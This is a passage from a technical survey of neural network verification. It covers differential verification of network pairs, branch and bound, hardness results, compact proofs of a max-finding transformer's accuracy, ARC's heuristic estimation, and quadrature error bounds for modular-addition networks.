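Equal slopes again give an upper bound of 1.025. The best slopes, with α − β = 0.0125, reduce it to 1.0125. No smaller upper bound is possible with one triangle per neuron, because at x = 0 the triangles allow p = q = ½, s = ¼ and p′ = q′ = 0, which gives an output of 1.0125 even though the networks never produce this combination of values. The lower bound stays at −1.

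Ordinary zonotope propagation has the same problem, because p and p′ each get their own new error term. A program that detected that they are the same neuron could give both the same term. p and p′ would then cancel, leaving 0.05s, and the bound would be [−0.01875, 0.025]. But this works only for exact copies. If the surrogate's weight is 0.99 instead of 1, the two neurons have different errors.

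Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tried stacking in *ReluDiff* on the easiest case, two identical networks, where the difference is zero everywhere. Neither of the two verifiers they tested could prove that the difference stayed below a small tolerance. ReluVal, which splits the input region repeatedly, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly doesn't split the region, so more time would not have helped.

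### Branch and bound

Cutting the region at x = 0 makes the stacked network's bound exact. On [0, 1], p and p′ are both x, while q and q′ are both 0, so the output is x + 0.05s − x = 0.05s, which lies in [0, 0.025]. On [−1, 0], s is 0 and everything else cancels, so the output is 0. The two halves together give [0, 0.025]. Cutting doesn't help if we bound f and g separately. On [0, 1], f still ranges over [0, 1.025] and g over [0, 1], so subtraction gives [−1, 1.025], as before.

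*Branch and bound* makes such cuts systematically. The verifier first bounds the whole problem and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, the relaxation usually yields an input that seems to violate the property, and the verifier runs the actual network on it. If the violation is real, the property is false and the verifier stops. If not, the bound was too loose, so the verifier splits the problem in two and starts again on each part.

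A split can divide the input region, as above, or fix the sign of a ReLU's input z. When it fixes the sign, one branch assumes z ≥ 0 and the other z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is linear on each branch. Once every ReLU is linear, linear programming gives the exact answer, so the method is complete.

A split helps only if the verifier uses the branch's assumption when it computes the bound. On the branch where z ≥ 0, the output F is at least F − βz for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on F − βz over the entire region is therefore a lower bound on F over the branch. The program can search for the best β (the β in α,β-CROWN) in the same way as for the slopes.

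A poor choice of split wastes the effort. Paulsen and colleagues give the function

ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂), with x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1].

Interval arithmetic gives [4, 17]. Splitting x₁ at 2 leaves this unchanged, although x₁ affects the output much more than x₂ does. Splitting x₂ at 0 makes both of its units linear and tightens the bound to [5, 16]. Verifiers use rules of thumb to estimate which split will tighten the bound most.

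### Why the exact problem is hard

With n unstable units there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and complete verification is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reluplex* by encoding 3-SAT, a known hard problem, as a network. 3-SAT asks whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

A simplified version of the encoding has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. The network adds up penalties. The first kind,

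x − ReLU(2x − 1),

is the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so it vanishes only when x is one of the two. The second kind has one penalty for each clause. For "A or B or not C" it is

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

If the inputs are 0 or 1, this is 0 exactly when the clause is true. The network's output is therefore never negative, and it reaches 0 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast, complete verifier could determine whether the output always stays above 0, so it would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

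Bounding a residual is no easier in the worst case than bounding a network, because if the surrogate always returns 0, the residual is the network itself. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) report proofs that two problems are NP-complete: finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by more than a given tolerance, and finding an input on which two classifiers choose different answers. These are worst-case results, and a particular network with few unstable units can still be easy to verify.

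### The limits of bounding without splitting

Other theorems limit what a method can prove in a single pass. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) showed that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Training the network differently would therefore not completely remove this limit.

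Linear relaxation is limited because it treats neurons one at a time. The imaginary point with p = ½ and p′ = 0 lies in the triangles for both p and p′, so no choice of slopes can exclude it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) unified most of the relaxations then in use in one framework. They then spent more than 22 years of processor time solving the framework's optimal relaxation exactly on image classifiers. It closed little of the gap between what faster methods could prove and what attacks could achieve. The results about the framework and its optimum are proved, but the size of the gap is an empirical finding about the networks they tested.

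*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) gets past this barrier by relaxing several neurons together. In the example, p and p′ are always equal, so the smallest convex set containing every reachable pair (p, p′) is a segment of the line p = p′. Relaxing them together would therefore make them cancel. α,β-CROWN gets some of this benefit from *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints that can link several neurons.

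Joint relaxations can still give loose bounds when a second layer computes the smaller of p and q as p − ReLU(p − q). One of p and q is always 0, so the true result is always 0. At x = −1 the pair (p, q) is (0, 1), and at x = 1 it is (1, 0). Any convex set that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint, (½, ½), where the second layer returns ½. So a method that passes on only a convex set enclosing the first layer's values, however tight, can't prove an upper bound below ½. Relaxing both layers together would solve this case, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev have since proved that relaxations over any fixed number of neurons and layers stay incomplete in general. Splitting the input region at x = 0 removes the problem here, since the reachable pairs in each half lie on a straight line.

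### Following the difference from neuron to neuron

*Differential verification* mostly avoids this problem for two networks with the same layout. It pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and bounds the difference within each pair, layer by layer, so the errors of two separate calculations don't build up before the subtraction.

Suppose a neuron has value n in f and n′ in g, and the next layer multiplies these by weights w and w′. Then

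wn − w′n′ = w′(n − n′) + (w − w′)n.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference caused by the change in weight. In the worked example, if we give g a copy of s with an output weight of 0, f and g have the same first layer, so all the differences there are zero. At the output, only the weight of s differs, so the residual is (0.05 − 0)·s, which lies in [0, 0.025]. Plain intervals give the exact answer without any splitting.

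ReLU requires a separate rule when the paired inputs differ. Let Δ = n − n′ be the difference between the network's input to ReLU and the surrogate's. ReLU preserves order and never increases the distance between two numbers, so the difference between the outputs lies between 0 and Δ. For example, if the network computes ReLU(x) and the surrogate computes ReLU(0.9x), with x in [−1, 1], then Δ = 0.1x and the rule bounds the output difference by [−0.1, 0.1]. The true range is [0, 0.1], while subtracting separate intervals for the two outputs gives [−0.9, 1].

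ReluDiff, the tool that Paulsen and colleagues built on this idea, also keeps ordinary ranges for both networks. Each neuron in a pair can be always on, always off or unstable, which makes nine cases. The difference passes through unchanged if both neurons are always on, and becomes zero if both are always off. In the other cases, ReluDiff combines the range of the difference with the ranges of the two neurons. If the resulting bound is too loose, it splits the range of the input that most affects the difference between the networks, even if that input has little effect on either network's output.

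The first version of ReluDiff replaced many differences by plain intervals, which lose their connection to the input. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, bound them by sloped planes instead. If Δ lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, then

−l(Δ − u)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(n) − ReLU(n′) ≤ u(Δ − l)/(u − l).

For Δ = 0.1x, the two limits are 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05. The gap between them is 0.1 everywhere, half the gap between the constant limits −0.1 and 0.1, and the 0.05x term can still cancel in a later layer. NeuroDiff also gives some of the unstable differences their own symbolic variables, like the error terms of a zonotope, so that they can cancel too.

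Paulsen and Wang show the effect on a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. They make the second network by rounding the first one's weights to whole numbers. For inputs in [−2, 2], bounding the networks separately puts the difference in [−21.83, 21.12]. ReluDiff narrows this to [−3.11, 2.56]. Sloped planes give [−1.97, 1.42], and named differences give [−1.65, 1.18].

The gains were of a similar kind on trained networks. Paulsen and colleagues took 49 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and recognising human activities from phone sensors, and compared each with a copy whose weights were cut from 32 to 16 bits. Using outward rounding, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 bounds on the difference, while ReluVal and DeepPoly each proved at most 413 on the stacked networks. In one group of aircraft problems, ReluVal checked more than 66 million pieces of the input region,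 compared with about 66 thousand for ReluDiff.

The largest digit network, with 4,096 hidden neurons, was much harder. The task was to prove that cutting the weights to 16 bits changed a score, typically between −10 and 10, by less than 1 when every pixel could vary by 3 grey levels out of 255. ReluDiff managed this for 22 of 100 images. NeuroDiff tightened the average single-pass bound from 0.59 to 0.20 on that task, and from 3.80 to 1.30 when pixels could vary by 8 levels. The bounds grew quickly with the size of the input region even though the two networks were very similar, since cutting a weight to 16 bits usually changes it by less than 0.1%.

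### Later methods and what they can compare

Teuber and colleagues combined the idea with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. It carries three zonotopes with shared error terms, one for each network and one for their difference. In eight of nine comparisons of numerical outputs, the median speedup over earlier tools was more than tenfold. On pruned networks for classifying particles at CERN, VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold. Pruning removes connections, so a network and its pruned version resemble a network and its circuit more closely than two copies at different precision do.

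The advantage disappeared when Teuber and colleagues checked only whether two classifiers always choose the same answer. They attribute this to a general limit of differential verification. Where a network's top two logits are almost tied, a tiny difference between the networks can change the answer, and a bound on that difference does not show how close the logits are to a tie. The advantage returned when they required agreement only where the network is confident. For explanations, this favours first certifying the size of the residual and then finding the inputs where the surrogate's margin exceeds 2δ.

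A surrogate may also use a different nonlinear function from the network. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to networks in which polynomials replace the activation functions, because encrypted computation requires them. Its rule for a pair of neurons needs limits on the slope of the original function σ, and the largest gap between σ and the polynomial π over the relevant range. These are enough because

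σ(n) − π(n′) = [σ(n) − σ(n′)] + [σ(n′) − π(n′)].

The slope limits bound the first bracket, and the gap bounds the second. The same decomposition would work for an explanation that replaces a smooth activation with a simpler curve.

Two other recent methods compare one network with itself on two nearby inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) represents each pair of inputs with a large error term that both share and a small error term for each, so the inputs can lie anywhere in the region but stay within ε of each other. The resulting tool handles networks with 500 ReLU units in one layer, while the previous tool reached 15 units in total. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on the sign of the difference Δ instead of the sign of a neuron's input.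 In a tiny example, splitting a neuron bounded the output difference to [−0.15, 0.15], and splitting on Δ bounded it to [−0.067, 0.15]. The method is incomplete, since knowing the sign of Δ still leaves the difference after ReLU anywhere between 0 and Δ. Patching with activations from another input also compares runs on two inputs, but those inputs are rarely close together.

For explanations, the main restriction is that each neuron in one network must correspond to a neuron in the other. Paulsen and Wang point out that setting weights to zero can remove connections or whole neurons, so a circuit with zeros outside it qualifies. A circuit with fixed patched values also qualifies, because a neuron with no incoming weights and a bias α ≥ 0 always outputs α. A surrogate written as a formula or a lookup table does not qualify unless it is first rewritten as a network of the same shape.

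Differential verification cancels only what f and g have in common, but a circuit also leaves out whole components. Suppose a circuit omits two neurons that contribute 5·ReLU(x) and −5·ReLU(x) to the full network, with x in [−1, 1]. The residual is zero everywhere, but the omitted neurons have no counterparts in the circuit to cancel against. Interval bounds on their contributions therefore give [−5, 5], and linear relaxation with the best slopes gives [−2.5, 2.5]. If omitted components largely offset one another, a proof has to bound their sum directly or split the region until the bounds reflect the cancellation.

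## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The methods in the previous section work on any network and do not use what it has learned. Gross and colleagues instead worked out how a set of transformers finds the largest of four numbers, then used that explanation to shorten a proof of the networks' accuracy. This was the first full attempt to turn a mechanistic explanation into a proof.

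### The network and its explanation

Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. It represents each of the 64 possible tokens as a vector of 32 numbers and gives its answer at the last of the four positions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

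The network has so few parts that multiplying its weight matrices together shows what it does with each token. Three 64 × 64 matrices matter most. The *score matrix* holds an attention score for each pairing of a last token with a token the head might attend to. The head exponentiates these scores and divides the results by their sum to get its attention weights. The *copying matrix* holds the logits that each token would add if the head attended only to that token. The *direct matrix* holds the logits that the last token adds without passing through the head. Two smaller matrices hold the effects of position.

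The measurements fit well with the explanation that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A token's score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in its value, whatever the last token is, so each step multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If a sequence contains 20 and 19, the 20 gets 77% of their combined attention. For every token above about 6, the largest logit in its row of the copying matrix is its own, and only about 0.01% of sequences contain no token above that. Position hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set its effect on the scores to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

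### From explanation to proof

A proof has to cover whatever the explanation leaves out, so a good fit is not enough. Each proof combines a general theorem with a computation, C, that turns the weights into a proved accuracy. The record of running C makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

The paper handles the unexplained parts of the network by *worst-case ablation*, which it calls "pessimal ablation". It replaces their contributions with the values that do the most damage, rather than with zeros, averages or sampled values. If the network still gives the right answer, it does so whatever the unexplained parts contribute.

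If an adversary could set the attention weights freely, it would put all the attention on a wrong token, and the proved accuracy would be 0%. A useful proof needs a set of bad cases that is small enough to check, includes the worst that can really happen, and adds little beyond that.

The longest proof is brute force, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof relies on the way attention averages. Choose a wrong answer and consider its lead, meaning its logit minus the logit of the right answer. The network is correct if every wrong answer has a negative lead. Leaving position aside, the head's contribution to the lead is the weighted average Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is the exponential of token i's score and vᵢ is the lead that the token would produce if it had all the attention. Take two of the four tokens, and let A and B be the sums of wᵢvᵢ and wᵢ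 over the other two. The contribution is then

(A + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) / (B + w₁ + w₂).

This always lies between

(A + 2w₁v₁) / (B + 2w₁) and (A + 2w₂v₂) / (B + 2w₂),

because adding the numerators and the denominators of two fractions gives a value between them. Those two fractions belong to sequences in which one token has replaced the other. So if the network is right on (17, 17, 42, 9) and on (5, 5, 42, 9), it must also be right on (17, 5, 42, 9).

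A proof therefore needs to check only sequences made of at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove a version that includes position, by assuming the worst order of the tokens and, separately, the worst effect of position on the logits. They call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

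The amount of computation saved grows with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established a lower bound of 88.4% on accuracy.

### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

The remaining proofs avoid looping over triples of tokens and consider only pairs. This requires a heavier use of the explanation.

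As one simplification, Gross and colleagues treat all sufficiently small tokens alike. They choose a gap g and assume that any token at least g below the maximum does as much harm as the most harmful token in that range. This worst-case assumption can still give a useful bound because the head attends more to larger numbers. If it received all the attention, a typical token could favour some wrong answer by about 43, while the maximum usually favours the right answer by at least 7. A token one below the maximum receives about 3.4 times less attention than the maximum, which reduces its harm to about 13 relative to the maximum's contribution, still more than 7. For a token four below the maximum, the harm is only about 0.3.

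The drawback is that the proofs count any sequence with a smaller number inside the gap as a failure, even if the network gets it right. The gap varies from case to case in the actual proofs, but a fixed gap of 4 shows roughly how much this loses. Only about (61/64)⁴, or 82.5%, of inputs have no smaller number within three of the maximum, so no proof with that gap could establish an accuracy above 82.5%.

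Another loss comes from adding terms that share a variable. Suppose we want a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z, and the functions have the following values.

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f for x = 0, 1 | 10, 12 | 0, 1 |
| g for z = 0, 1 | −10, −9 | 0, 1 |

The true minimum of f + g is 0. Minimising each function separately runs into the dependency problem again and gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because f reaches its minimum at y = 1 and g at y = 0. The *mean+diff trick* first averages f over x, which gives h = 11 for y = 0 and h = 0.5 for y = 1. The minimum of h + g is 0.5 and the minimum of f − h is −1. Adding them gives a lower bound of −0.5, which is much closer to the true minimum.

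The trick is sound for any f and g, but it helps only if f varies little with x. The explanation indicates which variables have little effect. In the transformer, for example, the direct matrix barely depends on the last token. The trick raises the sub-cubic proof's bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
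| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank scores, singular values only | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Low-rank direct matrix | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct matrix, singular values only | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |
| Both low-rank | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Both low-rank, singular values only | 2²² | 0.0003% |

Only the low-rank proofs use an explicit surrogate. A matrix has rank one if every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. If attention scores depended only on the token attended to, the score matrix would have rank one. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one pieces of decreasing size, and the sizes are called *singular values*. For the score matrix, the first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13. The proof therefore uses the first piece as a surrogate for the whole matrix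 and must bound the residual.

Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, so only differences within a row matter. The residual matrix's largest singular value, σ, gives one bound on these differences. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere gives the difference between two entries in each row. That vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2·σ. The proofs labelled "singular values only" use this bound, which is valid but loose.

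Gross and colleagues got much better results from a second limit, the *max row-diff trick*. For a row vector a and a matrix B, the largest difference between two entries of aB is at most

Σ |aₖ| · (largest minus smallest entry in row k of B).

A program can compute the spread of each row of B once and reuse it for every a. Using these spreads raised the proved accuracy for the direct matrix from 0.0003% to 63.3%. The lower figure is about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, probably sequences that repeat a single number four times, which the algorithm checks separately.

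The table also shows that the low-rank proofs lost accuracy without saving operations. The number of operations they need grows more slowly as the network gets larger, but a network with 64 tokens and vectors of length 32 is too small for that to matter. Gross and colleagues also found no way to shorten the part of the proof that deals with the copying matrix, so they still had to multiply it out in full. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the network implements the copying.

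### Does a better explanation give a better bound?

Gross and colleagues defined *unexplained dimensionality* to measure how much explanation a proof uses. It counts the values that a proof has to look up in the network because the explanation does not supply them. Brute force looks up 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof looks up only the entries of the five matrices, about 2¹⁴ values, and the low-rank score proofs look up about 2¹².

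Across the 102 proof strategies, lower unexplained dimensionality tended to go with shorter proofs. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since they designed all the strategies themselves. The measure also captures only how much structure a proof assumes, not how well that structure fits the network.

The tightness of the bound is a better test of fit. Comparing different strategies is misleading, because those that use more of the explanation also compress more and generally prove less. A fairer comparison keeps the strategy fixed and varies the network. Among the 151 networks, those with score matrices closer to rank one got tighter bounds. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted line is

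b / (true accuracy) = 0.00020 · (σ₁/σ₂) + 0.44,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the first two singular values. The ratio σ₁/σ₂ averages 620, and raising it by 100 adds about two percentage points. The line accounts for 41% of the variation between networks, and for 22 to 42% in the versions with longer sequences or more tokens. So a more accurate explanation does seem to give a better bound, but much else affects the bound too.

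C certifies one group of sequences at a time, so its computation shows which inputs the network is certain to get right, although the bound b alone does not. The same groups can therefore give a bound for inputs that are not uniformly distributed. Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks. Their networks also had no MLPs, though later proofs for modular addition cover networks with them.

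### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The general theorem is about exact real numbers, but the computer ran C in floating point, generally with 32 bits. Gross and colleagues explain that closing this gap would require proving that C's floating-point result is within some ε of its exact result, and that the network's accuracy in floating point is within some ε′ of its accuracy in exact arithmetic. The network as it runs would then have an accuracy of at least b − ε − ε′.

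They leave both calculations to future work and did not use outward rounding, so the bounds are proven only up to rounding error. The missing terms are probably small, but ε′ is hard to bound because accuracy jumps whenever the top two logits swap order. Bounding it would require counting the inputs on which those logits are nearly tied. The general theorem for the sub-cubic proofs also has only a proof sketch.

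### Small errors that compound

Gross and colleagues call their main obstacle *compounding structureless error*. The score matrix is a product of four smaller matrices: one from the embedding of the last token, two from the head, and one from the embedding of the token attended to. Multiplying them out takes more computation than the shortest proofs allow. A faster method splits each factor into a few leading pieces and a remainder, and bounds the product of the remainders.

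All four remainders look like random noise, and their product is small. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the largest difference within a row of this product is 1.85. One step in token value changes the score by about 7 before the head scales its scores, so the error is roughly a quarter of a step. Proving that the error is small is difficult without multiplying the matrices.

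| Method | Bound on the difference | In steps of token value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff trick, some matrices multiplied | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick, no matrices multiplied | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

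The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and it takes very little computation. With an error of 14 steps, a proof can hardly certify a sequence unless every smaller number is at least 14 below the maximum, and only about 40% of inputs meet that condition. The corresponding proof established 31.6% on average. An error bound of 390 steps is vacuous because the tokens span only 63.

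A small example shows why the bounds grow so fast. Suppose one matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 0.1, and another multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 4. Each can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 4, so a bound computed from only these two factors is 16, which allows for both matrices stretching the same direction. Their product actually multiplies both coordinates by 0.4, because each matrix shrinks the direction that the other stretches.

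If the remainders had a recognisable pattern, a short argument might show that the directions they stretch never line up. If they are noise, there may be no such argument. Gross and colleagues suspect this is common, and that often the only way to show that errors do not compound is to carry out the long calculation. Each further layer adds more factors to the product.

### Estimates in place of worst cases

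Errors that look random rarely combine in the worst way. A thousand errors of size 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.3 if their signs are random and independent. The smaller figure is probably much closer to the truth for the remainders above, but the weights of a trained network are fixed numbers, and nobody can prove that they behave as if they were independent.

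In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed studying such reasoning in its own right, starting from the presumption that two quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. They wanted a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and arguments about it and returns a best guess, which further arguments can revise. They wrote that no formal framework for this existed at the time. Gross and colleagues suggest that heuristic guarantees for typical cases might avoid compounding error.

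The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has based much of its research on this idea. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as verifying networks with mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones.

ARC gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no other information, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 changes this to 90.5, and an argument that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Interval arithmetic would start from [0, 180] and reach [9, 171] after the same two digits. The interval is guaranteed to contain the sum, while the estimate is likely to be close to it but has no error bound.

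Some people would accept a guess in place of a proof only if it met some standard of quality. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes one, the *matching sampling principle*. Under this principle, an estimator should predict a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in about the same time. If it has about as long as it takes to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs, its squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output. It must deduce its prediction from the network's structure, with the help of an explanation that is not much longer than the network's list of weights. The explanation does not have to be understandable to people.

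ARC expects the largest gains for rare failures. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, but seeing the failure itself would take around 10¹⁸. Hilton (2025) argued in *Low probability estimation* that such failures matter because they can become much more common when a network's inputs change.

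ARC met its standard for one class of networks, MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called *cumulant propagation*. It resembles bound propagation but passes statistics from layer to layer instead of enclosures. The statistics are the means of the activations, their covariances, and higher-order quantities called cumulants that measure how far a distribution is from normal. For a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error, the paper proves that the method beats sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the network.

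In tests on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. For events with probabilities of around one in 570,000, the method's relative error was below 30% on a computing budget equal to 5,695 samples, which would usually include no such event.

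These guarantees hold on average over random weights, so the error on a particular network can still be large. They also don't apply to trained networks, whose weights are not random draws. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem. ARC reported partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work on these networks, because the higher-order cumulants that the method neglects may be the largest.

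An estimate of an average also provides little information about the worst input. A residual with an average size of 0.001 could still be 10 on one input in 10,000. The presumption of independence can fail as well. If the three one-in-a-million conditions always occur together, the probability of failure is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. ARC's answer is that a good explanation would mention the connection. This assumes that such an explanation exists, an assumption that *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls the no-coincidence principle.

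A false explanation can also produce a false estimate, unlike a bad approximate inverse in a posteriori verification. ARC does not require its estimators to check the explanations they receive, because training may happen to select weights with an unusual average output. A program that watched the training could report this but might have no short way to prove it. To require verifiable explanations, ARC would have to multiply the allowed running time by the number of weights, which it does not expect to be feasible.

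## Networks trained on modular addition and group operations

The networks that found the largest of four numbers had no MLP. Two studies from late 2024 extended compact proofs to networks that depend on a layer of ReLU units. In both, the explanation gives a formula for what the network should output, and the proof bounds how far the trained weights deviate from that formula.

### Modular addition as an integral

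*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 58 and return the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each network has one layer, with every attention weight fixed at ½ and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. The trained networks get all 59² = 3,481 possible inputs right.

Earlier research had found that such networks place numbers on a circle. For a frequency k (a whole number times 2π/59), the number a becomes the point (cos ka, sin ka). Attention then averages the points for a and b. Since

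½(cos ka + cos kb) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2),

and the same holds for the sines, the MLP receives the sum a + b as the angle k(a + b)/2. To score a candidate answer c, the network needs cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer. The MLP therefore has to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues, who named this method the "pizza" algorithm, had confirmed the doubling by running every input, but that left open how ReLU units could do it.

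Yip and colleagues found the answer in the weights. Almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φᵢ, so its activation is proportional to ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)]. Its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φᵢ), with almost exactly twice the phase. The phases spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons is close to an integral over all phases, which has a simple value:

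∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. To check this, write θ for k(a + b)/2 + φ. The ReLU factor is cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and zero elsewhere. The other factor is cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels by symmetry, and the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over the remaining range is ⅔.

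The right-hand side is the surrogate. The network approximates it by *quadrature*, which estimates an area by adding up rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose width comes from the size of the neuron's weights and whose height is the integrand at φᵢ.

### Bounding the quadrature error

Yip and colleagues first split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero and is linear, so they treat it separately. The other part, without the factor ½, has the integrand

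h(φ) = |cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ).

Now sort the neurons by phase and lay their rectangles side by side from −π to π. Suppose neuron i's rectangle runs from l to r. The true area over that stretch depends on h(x) at every x, while the network uses the single height h(φᵢ). Whatever a, b and c are, the slope of h never exceeds 2. In other words, h has a Lipschitz constant of 2, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. The two heights therefore differ by at most 2|x − φᵢ|, and adding up all the rectangles gives

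quadrature error ≤ 2 · Σᵢ ∫ |x − φᵢ| dx,

with each integral running from l to r. If φᵢ lies inside its rectangle, the integral is ½[(φᵢ − l)² + (r − φᵢ)²]. If it lies outside, the integral is ½|(r − φᵢ)² − (l − φᵢ)²|. (The formula printed in the paper attaches these expressions to the wrong cases. This is presumably a slip in the text, but if the code does the same, the bounds below need recomputing.)

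An *angle-approximation error* also arises because a neuron's output phase ψᵢ is only approximately 2φᵢ. A cosine changes by no more than its angle does, so this adds at most Σ wᵢ|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|, where wᵢ is the width of the i-th rectangle.

Neither expression contains a, b or c, so one pass over the neurons bounds the error for every input and every candidate answer. The amount of computation grows with the number of neurons plus the number of input points, here 512 + 59. Running the MLP on every input takes about 228 million multiplications for each of its matrices (59² × 512 × 128, where 128 is the length of the residual stream vectors).

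The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses four frequencies. The errors in this table are fractions of the integral's average size, so a bound of 1 would be no better than claiming the integral is always zero.

| Frequency (× 2π/59) | Measured error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are non-vacuous by this rather lenient standard, but they are 11 to 16 times the measured errors, partly because the neurons' phases are unevenly spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054, with a standard deviation nearly as large. The formula gave a quadrature error of 0.59, but would have given about π × 0.054 = 0.17 if the neurons had been evenly spaced and equally weighted. In the real network, a stretch of the circle with too many neurons often lies next to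 one with too few, and their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues do not know how to compute that cancellation efficiently.

Because h repeats every half circle, they could tighten the bound by folding one half onto the other, which makes the rectangles narrower. For frequency 12, this lowered the total bound, including an angle error of 0.14, from 0.73 to 0.59. Dividing by the average size of the integral, 0.85, gives the 0.70 in the table. Splitting ReLU also mattered. For the whole ReLU, the best bound at frequency 12 was 0.55, which is vacuous because it exceeds the average size of the integral, 0.42.

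The result held in more than one network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total. For 295 of these, all the measured errors were below 0.1, and the median bound on the integral was 0.40, less than half of 0.85.

None of these bounds proves that a network adds correctly. They leave out the x/2 part of ReLU, the MLP's constant terms, the smaller frequencies in each neuron and the path that bypasses the MLP. Computing the bounds takes linear time only once the phases and widths are known. Checking that the weight matrices have this form takes at least 59 × 512 steps, and Yip and colleagues leave a faster check to future work.

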